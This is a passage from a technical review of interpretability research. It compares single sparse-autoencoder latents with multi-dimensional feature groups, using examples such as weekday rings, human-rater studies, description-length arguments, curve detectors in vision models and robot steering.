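About a quarter of the active latents passed. If the model and the students each accepted a quarter, they would agree on 62.5% of latents by chance, and a kappa of 0.61 would mean they actually agreed on about 85%. Disagreement about 15% of the latents can't explain a gap of 67 points.

The difference between the two tests could explain much more of the gap. An offset is judged only on its passages, whereas a latent fails if its description is poor, even when the passages that activate it clearly share a concept. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, people could often see what the passages that most strongly activated a latent had in common without reading a label, so 0.29 probably understates how well latents would do on the offsets' test. For a fair comparison, raters could look at passages where a latent is about equally active,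 next to passages where it is inactive, and answer the same question about a shared concept that was used for offsets.

The formula might also favour the regions, because it adds up lengths. Suppose an autoencoder represents an activation with one latent of length 10 and 100 latents of length 1, all perpendicular. The large latent accounts for half of the squared length but only 9% of the summed length, so a good explanation of it would add little to the score. This seems to have mattered little in practice. The interpretable latents made up about 25% of the total by count and 29% by length, which suggests large latents were not much easier to interpret than small ones.

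The fraction also excludes whatever the reconstruction leaves out. At three of the four layers tested, the models with 8,000 regions had 2% to 51% higher reconstruction error than the autoencoders.

Even with matched criteria, the neighbour test could not show that anyone understands a curve. On the weekday ring, with many sentences for each day, the ten points nearest to a Tuesday sentence would all be about Tuesday and the ten farthest would be about Friday or Saturday, so raters would accept the offset. They would also accept it if the days were in random order around the ring, because the nearest points would still share a day and the farthest would still be about other days. To test the curve, raters would also have to judge points at intermediate distances. The 0.96 is also not the acceptance rate for offsets alone, because it combines them with the centres, which carry no information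 about position within a region.

Two related tasks suggest that people find variation within a region harder to judge than the region's theme. Three people agreed perfectly on whether each of 29 regions covered a broad theme or a narrow pattern. For each of 58 axes within regions, other raters read the 12 passages at each end and decided whether the passages shared a meaning, a form or nothing. Their average kappa was only 0.29, lower than their agreement with a language model (0.44). The axes may explain some of this disagreement, because they are arbitrary and can mix several patterns.

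### Forced choices and pointing tasks for vision models

Researchers who study vision models have used new images to test how well people understand units. In the usual forced-choice test, a participant sees images that strongly activate a unit and images that barely activate it, then picks which of two new images strongly activates it.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people need to understand the unit to pass. It replaced the strongly activating images with images from the middle of the activation ranking (25,000th out of 50,000), which carry almost no information about the unit. Participants should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% over 2,480 trials and 53.6% over 1,840 trials with the models ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32, respectively. They could still tell from the barely activating images what the unit did not respond to,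 and so rule out an answer.

This advantage can change how models rank. In an earlier study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. But ViT-B/32 was 27 points above its own baseline, while ResNet-50 was 23 points above its own.

The farthest points in the region ratings may allow a similar shortcut. If they are all about sport, a rater may accept the nearest points just because those are not about sport. Researchers could measure this by secretly replacing the nearest points with random ones from the same region and counting how often raters still accept the offset.

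Colin and colleagues removed the alternatives from their own tests. In one task, participants studied images that activate a latent and then clicked on the part of a new image where they expected the latent to be active. In the other, they described the latent in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 participants and compares six vision models.

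Models whose latents were easy to locate also tended to get more plausible and more consistent descriptions. Participants' confidence was a poor predictor of how well they located or described latents. They were most confident about DINOv2 (3.68), but it had the lowest scores for locating latents and for agreement between descriptions.

These results are about single directions, and the participants had an image to point at, which a ring of activations does not provide. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well people would understand a ring. The design is more useful, because raters could click on a drawing of the ring just as Colin and colleagues' participants clicked on an image. The control with uninformative examples would also work for explanations in words.

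### Learning a cycle from examples

Psychologists study function learning, in which people see pairs of numbers or lengths and learn to predict one from the other. This research is relevant to people who have to work out a ring from examples and their coordinates, because each coordinate rises and falls in a wave as a point moves steadily around the ring.

*A rational model of function learning* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2015) collects human error rates from earlier experiments. In one experiment, the average error was 0.18 for a straight line, 0.28 for a quadratic curve and 0.68 for a cyclic function. The paper describes cyclic relationships as especially difficult, but not impossible, to learn.

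People also tend to see straight lines where there are none. Lucas and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants formed chains, each learning from the previous participant's answers. Some chains began with a U-shaped curve and others with random points, but later answers tended towards the same rising straight line. In other experiments, people answered as if several straight lines overlapped, even though one curve would have fitted the data. A rater who sees the coordinates of seven days might describe one line for the first half of the week and another for the second, without noticing that the days form a ring.

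Some of the difficulty comes from having to remember the examples. León Villagrá, Preda and Lucas (2018), in *Data Availability and Function Extrapolation*, asked 322 people to predict 40 points from a linear, quadratic or periodic function. Participants had to get each point to within 0.05 before moving on, and then predicted 40 more without feedback. One group saw a scatter plot that kept all the earlier points visible. A second group saw a plot where each point disappeared after they answered, and a third saw the values as the sizes of two bars.

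The average error on the last 40 points was 0.24 for the periodic function, 0.14 for the quadratic and 0.11 for the line. Across all functions, it was 0.10 when the points stayed visible and 0.19 in each of the other groups, so the scatter plot helped only if people could keep looking at the data, and it then helped about equally with every function. León Villagrá and colleagues' statistical model implies an error of about 0.16 for the periodic function with all points visible, compared with 0.05 for the line. A picture that stays visible should therefore help raters, but they may still find a cycle harder than a line.

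Even young children can continue a visible shape to some extent. *Intuitions of mathematical curves in young children's drawings* reports that when five- and six-year-olds extended drawn waves, they drew their own waves closer together if the original waves were closer together.

Some adults assume a cycle that the data don't show. *Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences* reports that some who learn a V-shaped function extend it as a repeating zigzag. Raters could make the same mistake with a feature that bends without closing into a loop, such as the U that Tiblias and colleagues found for the years of the twentieth century.

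These experiments probably overstate how hard it is to understand a parameterized explanation. The participants had to discover the function themselves, while someone reading the explanation learns from it that the days lie around a ring in calendar order. The results apply more directly to a researcher trying to write that explanation from a table of coordinates.

### When the rater already knows the order

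Like a simulator, a person who sees only the label "names of weekdays" will probably assume calendar order, and may score as well as someone who has read the full explanation. A test that uses weekdays could therefore make circular features seem easier to understand than they usually are.

Prior knowledge can also override what people have just learned. Byun, in *Interaction between prior knowledge and type of nonlinear relationship on function learning*, taught people functions that matched their existing knowledge to different degrees. Even participants who had learned a function very well tended to fall back on their prior knowledge when predicting values outside the range they had practised. If a model stored the weekdays out of calendar order, raters might read the correct explanation and still answer as if the weekdays were in their usual order.

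The error of 0.68 for cyclic functions also comes from Byun's thesis. In that experiment, the effect of prior knowledge depended on the shape of the function, so the error may reflect prior knowledge as well as the difficulty of cycles.

### Circles, strips and colours

People may find a cycle easier to read in a straight layout than in a ring. In *A Comparison of Radial and Linear Charts for Visualizing Daily Patterns* (2019), Waldner, Diehl and colleagues showed 92 non-experts the number of traffic accidents in each hour of the day, using four layouts: a pair of 12-hour clock faces, one 24-hour circle, a pair of 12-hour bar charts and one 24-hour bar chart. Over all the tasks, participants answered most accurately and efficiently with the single 24-hour bar chart, and they also preferred it. The researchers had expected the clock faces to make daily patterns easiest to interpret, since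 people learn to read clocks as children.

Waldner and colleagues describe similar results for longer cycles. In one earlier study of data covering several weeks, people did better with straight charts on every task. In another, people viewed weekly, monthly and yearly patterns on mobile phones, and they were generally faster with straight charts and about equally accurate with both kinds. But in a study of very small charts of daily data, circular designs helped people compare times, though not amounts.

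That exception matters because raters of a ring also have to compare positions rather than amounts. For example, they have to judge whether Sunday is closer to Monday or to Thursday. Chart readers, by contrast, often look for the tallest bar or compare two values, and people judge lengths more accurately than areas or angles. Waldner and colleagues did ask participants to find a given hour, but they left out the hours between twelve and one to avoid confusing noon with midnight, so this task did not test the point where the day starts again. A useful test would compare a ring with a straight strip of days that repeats Monday after Sunday.

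Colour can connect the examples to the picture. Fel and colleagues colour the parts of an image according to their position within a group's subspace, so one group can mark a rabbit's nose and eyes in different colours. Fel, Kowal and Byun give more examples for general readers in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*. For a group that responds to arches, the bottom of an arch is red, the middle yellow and the top green, and a plot next to the images shows the activations in the same colours. Another group varies from the wrist to the fingertips of a hand holding an object. They also show a video of a wolf in which the colours follow different parts of its body. They report no test of whether these displays help people understand a group.

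The same method would work for text. A page of example sentences could colour each day name by its position on the ring, with a paler shade where the feature is weak. A colour wheel suits a ring because its hues also wrap around, so Sunday and Monday would have similar colours. A palette that runs from light to dark would be better for a scale with two ends, such as the character count, because a colour wheel would make the lowest and highest values look alike.

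Colouring points by position makes any plot look orderly, because nearby points get similar colours even if they have nothing in common. The evidence comes from the sentences, which should have similar meanings when they have similar colours. To test whether raters can see this, a researcher could show them two copies of the same sentences, one with the real colours and one with the colours shuffled, and ask which copy has the real colours.

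Fel, Kowal and Byun also lay a grid over a group's subspace and generate an image at each point, which produces a series of gradually changing pretzels, hats or cups of coffee. A similar grid could mislead people about the weekday ring in Llama-3.1-8B, because the points between the days have no known meaning. A picture of the ring should therefore show seven separate dots with no line joining them.

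### A trial with human raters

A trial should test whether a parameterized explanation helps people predict positions better than an ordinary label does, and whether a picture adds anything. That gives four main conditions:

| Text | Picture | Source of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary label | None | Prior knowledge or guessing |
| Ordinary label | Ring with some values missing | The picture and prior knowledge |
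| Parameterized explanation | None | The text and prior knowledge |
| Parameterized explanation | Ring with some values missing | Any of these |

The question has to be the same in every condition. A good choice is to show the rater three new sentences and ask whether the first sentence's activation is closer to the second's or the third's. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy, and the rater doesn't need to know about axes or angles. In the picture conditions, raters could also click where they expect a new sentence to fall, and the researcher could measure the error in steps around the ring.

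Overall accuracy on these comparisons can hide a basic misunderstanding. On an evenly spaced weekday ring, there are 84 ways to choose a reference day and two other days at different distances from it. A rater who imagines the week as a straight line from Monday to Sunday would get 68 of them right, or 81%. The other 16 depend on knowing that Sunday is next to Monday on the ring, such as whether Sunday is closer to Monday or to Thursday. The researcher should report accuracy on those 16 separately.

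The picture must not reveal the answers. If it shows all seven days, raters can read the distances from it. If only one day is missing, they can tell from the gap where it belongs. If two days that are not neighbours are missing, raters who have only the label and the picture must guess which day goes in which gap, unless they can work it out from the calendar.

Raters already know the order of the weekdays, so the trial needs a cycle that is unfamiliar to them. The simplest way to make one is to disguise the weekday ring. The researcher measures the activations on ordinary sentences, then replaces the day names with invented words such as "dovan" and "telk" in everything the raters see. The sentences must contain no other clue to the day, and the label becomes "names of days in an unfamiliar calendar". The positions are unchanged, so the difference in raters' accuracy between the two versions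 shows how much familiarity helps. With only the label, raters should be right about half the time when the three sentences contain different invented names. The parameterized explanation lists the names in order, so raters can use it to work out the answer.

The trial should also include a curve that doesn't close, to catch raters who assume that every scale wraps around. The U-shaped arrangement of years could work, if the researcher first confirms that shape in the model being tested.

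Each rater should take part in all four conditions, but with a different concept in each, because someone who has read the full explanation of the weekday ring can't go back to knowing only its label. The researcher can rotate the concepts so that each appears equally often in each condition, and keep the real and disguised weekdays apart.

A parameterized explanation is also longer than a label, and raters may pay more attention to a longer text. Some raters should therefore see a label padded to the same length with true details that don't concern position. Others should see an explanation of a different feature. This would show how well raters can do from the questions alone, as the uninformative images did for Colin and colleagues.

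To compare a group with single directions, the researcher can add a condition with seven separate labels, one for each latent. The labels' invented names don't show order, so this setup would itself cause raters to do badly on the distance questions. The researcher should therefore also ask raters whether a given latent or group is active in a new passage. Separate labels could work as well as the group's explanation for that question, or better.

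To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 60% to 70%, a study would need about 350 independent answers per condition. The real number would be higher, because answers from the same person or about the same feature tend to be alike. In a pilot, Colin and colleagues found that testing more features stabilised their averages more than repeating trials on the same ones. Testing many features is difficult here because researchers have identified few clear rings. A first trial could therefore show whether people understand these particular features, but not how well they understand curved features in general.

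The main result would be the difference between the padded label and the parameterized explanation for the disguised weekdays. If the explanation helps there but not with the real names, people can use a description of the ring but don't need one when they already know the order of the days. If it helps only together with the picture, researchers should publish the two together. Giving the same questions to a language model would show whether explanations that score well with a simulator also help people.

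## Comparing curved features with single directions

Until someone runs such a trial, the choice between groups and single latents rests on argument and on measurements that don't involve readers. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla and colleagues argue for geometric units, but they accept that an autoencoder that reconstructs activations accurately must preserve their geometry. The disagreement is therefore about which description is easier to find, check and use, not about whether the latents contain the weekday ring.

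### The case for single latents

A single latent has a short label that a researcher can check on new text. On the standard presence test in GPT-2, single latents scored three to five points above groups, which averaged 83.2%. Even Fel, Kowal and Byun, who developed and promote groups, concede that the assumption of straight lines has worked well for autoencoders.

Researchers can often rebuild a curve from its latents. Gurnee and colleagues found the curve for character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku through its latents. They note that the geometric approach takes a lot of researcher time and is straightforward only for a known continuous quantity. For the more semantic steps of the line-breaking task, they used only latents.

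Critics reply that autoencoders learn different latents in different runs, which would make them a poor basic unit. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that the latents are more stable than this suggests. They assume that every activation is a sum of fixed directions with at most $K$ of them active. They prove that if every combination of $K$ features occurs in varied enough strengths, no other well-behaved set of directions describes the activations as compactly. A set with fewer directions would need at least $2K$ of them active on some input. They also prove that a small autoencoder with suitable sparsity should recover the most common features, and that larger ones should keep these while adding rarer ones.

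Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two models that turn texts into vectors, using autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the features in autoencoders with roughly 4,000 latents had a match in all five larger sizes. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features, while at most 15% of principal components were shared, and usually none were. The theory also predicts that a broad feature that splits into narrower ones as the autoencoder grows should return at still larger sizes, and they found cases of this.

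This is good evidence that many latents are reproducible, but a reproducible latent can still be a piece of a curve, as the character-count latents in Haiku are. The uniqueness proof also doesn't apply to latents that exclude one another, because not every combination of them occurs. For example, latents for Tuesday and Friday would seldom both be active at the word "Tuesday".

### The case for the geometric unit

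Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* sets a demanding test for understanding a model's activation space. Someone who hears the explanation should be able to build a working equivalent of the space. Suppose the explanation is a list of 100 million labelled latents and an instruction to make their directions almost perpendicular to one another. A space built from it would have a latent for each weekday, but the days would not be in calendar order. Including every latent's exact direction would fix this, but Apollo Research rules that out because nobody understands the full table of directions.

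The post also suggests that many other structures have gone unnoticed because they are harder to see than a circle in a plane. This is a guess, since Engels and colleagues found only three circles among 1,000 clusters in GPT-2.

An account that uses only latents may be true but have far more pieces and interactions than the computation needs, which Gurnee and colleagues call a "complexity tax". For example, Haiku compares the character count with the line width. If each quantity had ten latents, describing the comparison would take up to 100 pairwise weights, while the geometric account has one attention head aligning two curves. After finding one such head, the researchers used the geometric account to predict, correctly, that the model would need others to give the combined output its curvature.

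The researchers acknowledge that the tax argument has limits. They regard any true description that an automated method can find as a considerable achievement, and they expect some computations to need a different simplification, such as a hierarchy.

Bhalla and colleagues trace three familiar problems with autoencoders to curved features. Latents may differ between runs because they can tile a curve in many equally good ways. Steering with one latent may work poorly because it pushes the activation off the curve instead of along it. Automated labels may be poor because each latent covers only a fragment of the curve. The researchers conclude that geometric objects should be the basic units of interpretability.

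Curves could cause all three problems, but the study doesn't show how much of each they cause. One could test this by checking whether latents that tile a known curve vary more between runs than latents that don't. The study's steering results don't settle the matter either. Moving Llama-3.1-8B's activation from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday changed the output probabilities smoothly, but *Spokes, not a Ring* found that late-layer steering can look smooth even when the days have separate positions.

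Learned groups can also split a feature between them. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that once a group has at least as many dimensions as a feature, putting the whole feature in one group minimises their training objective, but training may not reach such a solution. In their vision models, Jerpelea and Ananthram had to remove several groups at once to see the effect of removing one concept.

Researchers who use groups also have to choose their size. Jerpelea and Ananthram tried mixing groups of one, two and three dimensions on synthetic data, so that training could assign each feature to a group of the right size. They calculated that a correct assignment would lower the reconstruction error, but training did not find it with any of the four selection methods they tried. So researchers who use groups don't have to assume that every feature has one dimension, but they usually have to assume some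 other number.

### Counting the bits

To put both kinds of unit on one scale, Fel and colleagues measure description length, the number of bits needed to transmit an activation to within a permitted error. For $G$ units with $k$ active, it is

$$L = \log_2 \binom{G}{k} + L_{\text{values}} + L_{\text{residual}} + \frac{1}{N} L_{\text{dictionary}}$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to identify the active units. The other terms are the bits needed for the values of those units, for the part of the activation that the units don't explain, and for the table of directions, whose bits are spread over $N$ tokens.

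Suppose four three-dimensional features are active out of 1,000. Naming four of 1,000 groups costs

$$\log_2 \binom{1000}{4} \approx 35 \text{ bits}$$

An autoencoder that spends three latents on each feature has to name 12 of 3,000, which costs

$$\log_2 \binom{3000}{12} \approx 110 \text{ bits}$$

Both codes then transmit 12 values. The groups are cheaper because one name switches on three directions.

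The gap depends on how the latents divide up the features. If each feature had 32 latents tiling it and only one was active at a time, the code would name 4 of 32,000 latents, which takes about 55 bits, and send four values instead of 12. If instead the three latents for each feature always switched on together, a list of the 1,000 sets would take about 19,000 bits, or 0.02 bits per token over a million tokens. Naming the active sets would then take 35 bits, the same as naming groups. This is the argument for rebuilding curves from latents, expressed in bits. It fails if the latents are diluted, as Bhalla and colleagues found in Llama, because no small fixed set then accounts for the whole curve.

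The cost of a value depends on how much it varies. Fel and colleagues charge

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\delta}\right)$$

bits for a coordinate with variance $\sigma^2$ and permitted error $\delta$. A coordinate whose variance is 15 times the permitted error costs two bits. They apply the same formula to each direction of the residual. Wider groups therefore cost more in values and less in residual, and the best width balances the two.

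The permitted error comes from tests on DINOv3, an image model from Meta. Fel and colleagues coarsened its activations step by step and checked how well simple classifiers could still use them. Performance on classification and segmentation barely dropped until the activations had lost about 20% of their variance. Depth estimation was more sensitive and kept 95% of its accuracy only if the activations lost no more than about 10% of their variance.

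### The results for DINOv3

Fel and colleagues trained 288 featurizers on DINOv3, varying their type, the number of groups, the number of active groups and the group width, which ranged from 1 to 32 dimensions. With 20% error allowed, the Grassmannian featurizer gave its shortest descriptions at widths of two to four dimensions, and it beat single directions at every number of groups and every sparsity tested. The best width fell somewhat as the number of groups rose.

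The result is less clear for the other two versions. The vanilla version's description was shortest with groups of one, two or three dimensions, so single directions sometimes did as well as wider groups. The group-lasso version tolerated the widest groups but left more unexplained. Fel and colleagues note that the minima are shallow, and they are more confident that groups have a general advantage than that any particular width is best.

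The comparison also doesn't test the saving from 110 bits to 35. Each curve in the plots keeps the number of units and the number active fixed while the width grows. Naming 32 of 32,768 units takes about 362 bits whether each has one dimension or four. The measured saving must therefore come from a smaller residual, which more than offsets the bits needed for the extra values and directions. A comparison that held the total number of directions and active values equal would show how much the grouping itself saves.

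Fel and colleagues also estimate that visual concepts have about three dimensions on average. They use the stable rank, which compares the total variation in a group with the variation along its widest direction. The stable rank levelled off between two and four even when each group had 16 dimensions available. But their effective rank, which gives more weight to directions with less variation, is about ten of the 16 for two of the three versions. The estimate of three dimensions therefore describes where most of the variation lies, and a full explanation of a group might need more dimensions.

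Describing a feature in fewer bits doesn't necessarily make it easier to understand. A compressed file is shorter than the original text, but nobody can read it without a program. Description length counts the numbers in the table of directions but doesn't count any words, so it accepts a purely numerical description, which Apollo Research's test rules out. A group that combines days, months, years and seasons might still need a long explanation even if its code is short.

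No published study seems to have measured the full description length of groups in a language model, but we can calculate the first term for Dalili and Mahdavi's GPT-2 autoencoders. Naming 20 of 4,096 groups takes about 179 bits, and naming 120 of 24,576 latents takes about 1,089. The groups reconstruct GPT-2's activations less well, so their residual would probably take more bits to encode, but nobody has calculated how many more. The 1,089 bits are also an overestimate if some latents predictably occur together, since a better code could use that pattern to name them in fewer bits.

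Dalili and Mahdavi report that groups of directions reduce feature splitting in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, which suggests that groups can suit language models. But Fel and colleagues suspect that groups would be a poor match for language, where the right unit may have to reflect hierarchy or change over time.

### Three descriptions of the same curve detectors

Researchers have described the curve detectors in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, using neurons, latents and a group, which allows a direct comparison. In 2020, Cammarata and colleagues showed that certain neurons each respond to curves at a particular orientation. These neurons left gaps between orientations, and in 2024 Gorton found latents that filled most of the gaps. Each neuron or latent has a simple label, such as "curves at about 40 degrees", and together they cover the full 360 degrees.

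Fel and colleagues then trained a featurizer with 16-dimensional groups and found one group that was active at every orientation. They showed the network synthetic curves, turned the orientation $\theta$ through a full circle, and split the group's contribution $m(\theta)$ into waves, or harmonics:

$$m(\theta) = \sum_{\omega} \big(a_\omega \cos \omega\theta + b_\omega \sin \omega\theta\big)$$

Here $a_\omega$ and $b_\omega$ are vectors, and $m(\theta)$ is measured from its average. The first harmonic repeats every 360 degrees and accounts for 59% of the variance. The second accounts for 18% and repeats every 180 degrees, so it is the same for a curve and for that curve rotated by 180 degrees. The third repeats every 120 degrees and accounts for 12%.

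Some curve-detecting neurons respond twice per full turn, at orientations 180 degrees apart. Fel and colleagues propose that these neurons read the second harmonic, which would explain this older puzzle. A list of neurons with their preferred orientations records the double response but doesn't connect it to the rest of the curve-detector family.

To check that the higher harmonics were not noise, the researchers kept the first harmonic of the group's input and replaced everything else with random noise of the same strength. The second and third harmonics then carried only 0.04% each. The group distorts the proportions somewhat, making the feature look more like a plain circle than it is. In the network's own response, the first three harmonics carry 44%, 26% and 17%.

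Fel, Kowal and Byun's claim that nobody had documented these harmonics before seems too strong, since Gurnee and colleagues note that Gorton had already observed similar ripples in the curve-detector latents. Narrow detectors also imply higher harmonics, because a single slow wave cannot produce a narrow peak. Fel, Kowal and Byun's contribution is to put the harmonics in one place, where researchers can measure the share of each.

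These shares also limit how well an explanation can predict position. An explanation that places the orientations on a plain circle can reach an $R^2$ of at most 0.59 on the synthetic curves, even when every orientation is correct. Adding the second harmonic raises the limit to 0.77, and adding the third raises it to 0.89. The separate labels for neurons and latents are easier to read than any of these formulas, but they don't give a position in the group's subspace.

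### Steering robots with groups and latents

*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) compares three-dimensional groups with single latents by how useful they are for control. The models take camera images, an instruction and the robot's state as input, and they output movements. The researchers trained both kinds of unit with the same procedure on about 52 million activations, so the comparison is unusually well matched.

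In one test, two objects lay at opposite ends of a table and the instruction named one of them. The researchers used an automated search to find the fewest units they could alter to redirect the robot's first movement to the other object. They then applied the same alteration to new recordings and measured its effect as a percentage of the effect of replacing the entire activation.

| What the alteration changes | Groups: number altered | Groups: effect on new recordings | Latents: number altered | Latents: effect on new recordings |
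|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which object the instruction names | 2.15 | 83.8% | 3.50 | 81.9% |
| Where the model perceives each object | 20.40 | 84.6% | 36.25 | 97.3% |
| The position to reach for | 1.00 | 99.7% | 1.00 | 98.2% |

Groups needed fewer units in two of the three cases, but each group has three coordinates. The groups used about 6, 61 and 3 coordinates, and the latents used 3.5, 36 and 1. Someone who has to read a label for every altered unit would prefer the groups if a group's label is no more than about twice as long as a latent's. Latents transferred better to new recordings when the alteration concerned perception.

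Groups did better than latents when a real robot carried out the whole task. The researchers told the robot to put one object in a basket, then altered the activation on the object's name so that it would choose another. The robot put the other object in the basket in 56 of 60 trials (93.3%) with groups and 45 of 60 (75.0%) with latents. If the trials were independent, the true difference would probably lie between 6 and 31 percentage points. But the trials cover only three pairs of objects, each swapped both ways, so they test just six alterations with groups and six with latents.

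The study also used a group to find training data. One group was active when a robot recovered from a failed grasp. The researchers excluded the matching moments, 1.38% of the training tokens, from the training signal and retrained the model. They then closed the gripper by hand before a grasp and measured how long the robot took to reopen it. Retraining increased this time from 3.13 to 12.93 seconds according to the paper's table, but from 1.89 to 14.25 seconds according to its text. The robot still completed all 20 ordinary trials. A group can therefore be useful for selecting data, but the researchers did not try a single latent, so the experiment doesn't show that groups are better for this purpose.

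### A reporting sheet for one feature

No single number covers what these comparisons measure. A group can save bits and still lower the presence score, or steer a robot well and still be hard to describe. Researchers could instead report six results for each feature, all from the same model and layer. For the weekday ring, the published findings fill only part of the sheet, and they come from several models:

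| Entry | Result for the weekday ring | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Presence score | Not measured | |
| Position score | Not measured | |
| Result between known values | Seven separate positions, with no known meaning for the points between them (*Spokes, not a Ring*) | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Causal result | In early layers, moving the activation to another day's position changes the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activation (Engels and colleagues) | Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B |
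| Human result | Not measured | |
| Length of explanation | 66 words, compared with 3 for "names of weekdays" | Text written for Llama-3.1-8B |

Some published numbers can't fill the gaps because they measure other things. The 83.2% presence score is an average over many groups, and the human ratings of 0.96 for regions and 0.29 for autoencoders don't cover the weekday ring. The ring's 0.96 in Llama-3.1-8B is only an upper limit on a position score, since no simulator made predictions.

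The researcher can use the same sheet for single latents by treating all the latents that cover a feature as one entry. Seven labels such as "the word Monday" take 21 words, 45 fewer than the explanation of the ring. The researcher should then run the same position test on both texts, with the day names disguised so that the simulator can't get the calendar order from them.
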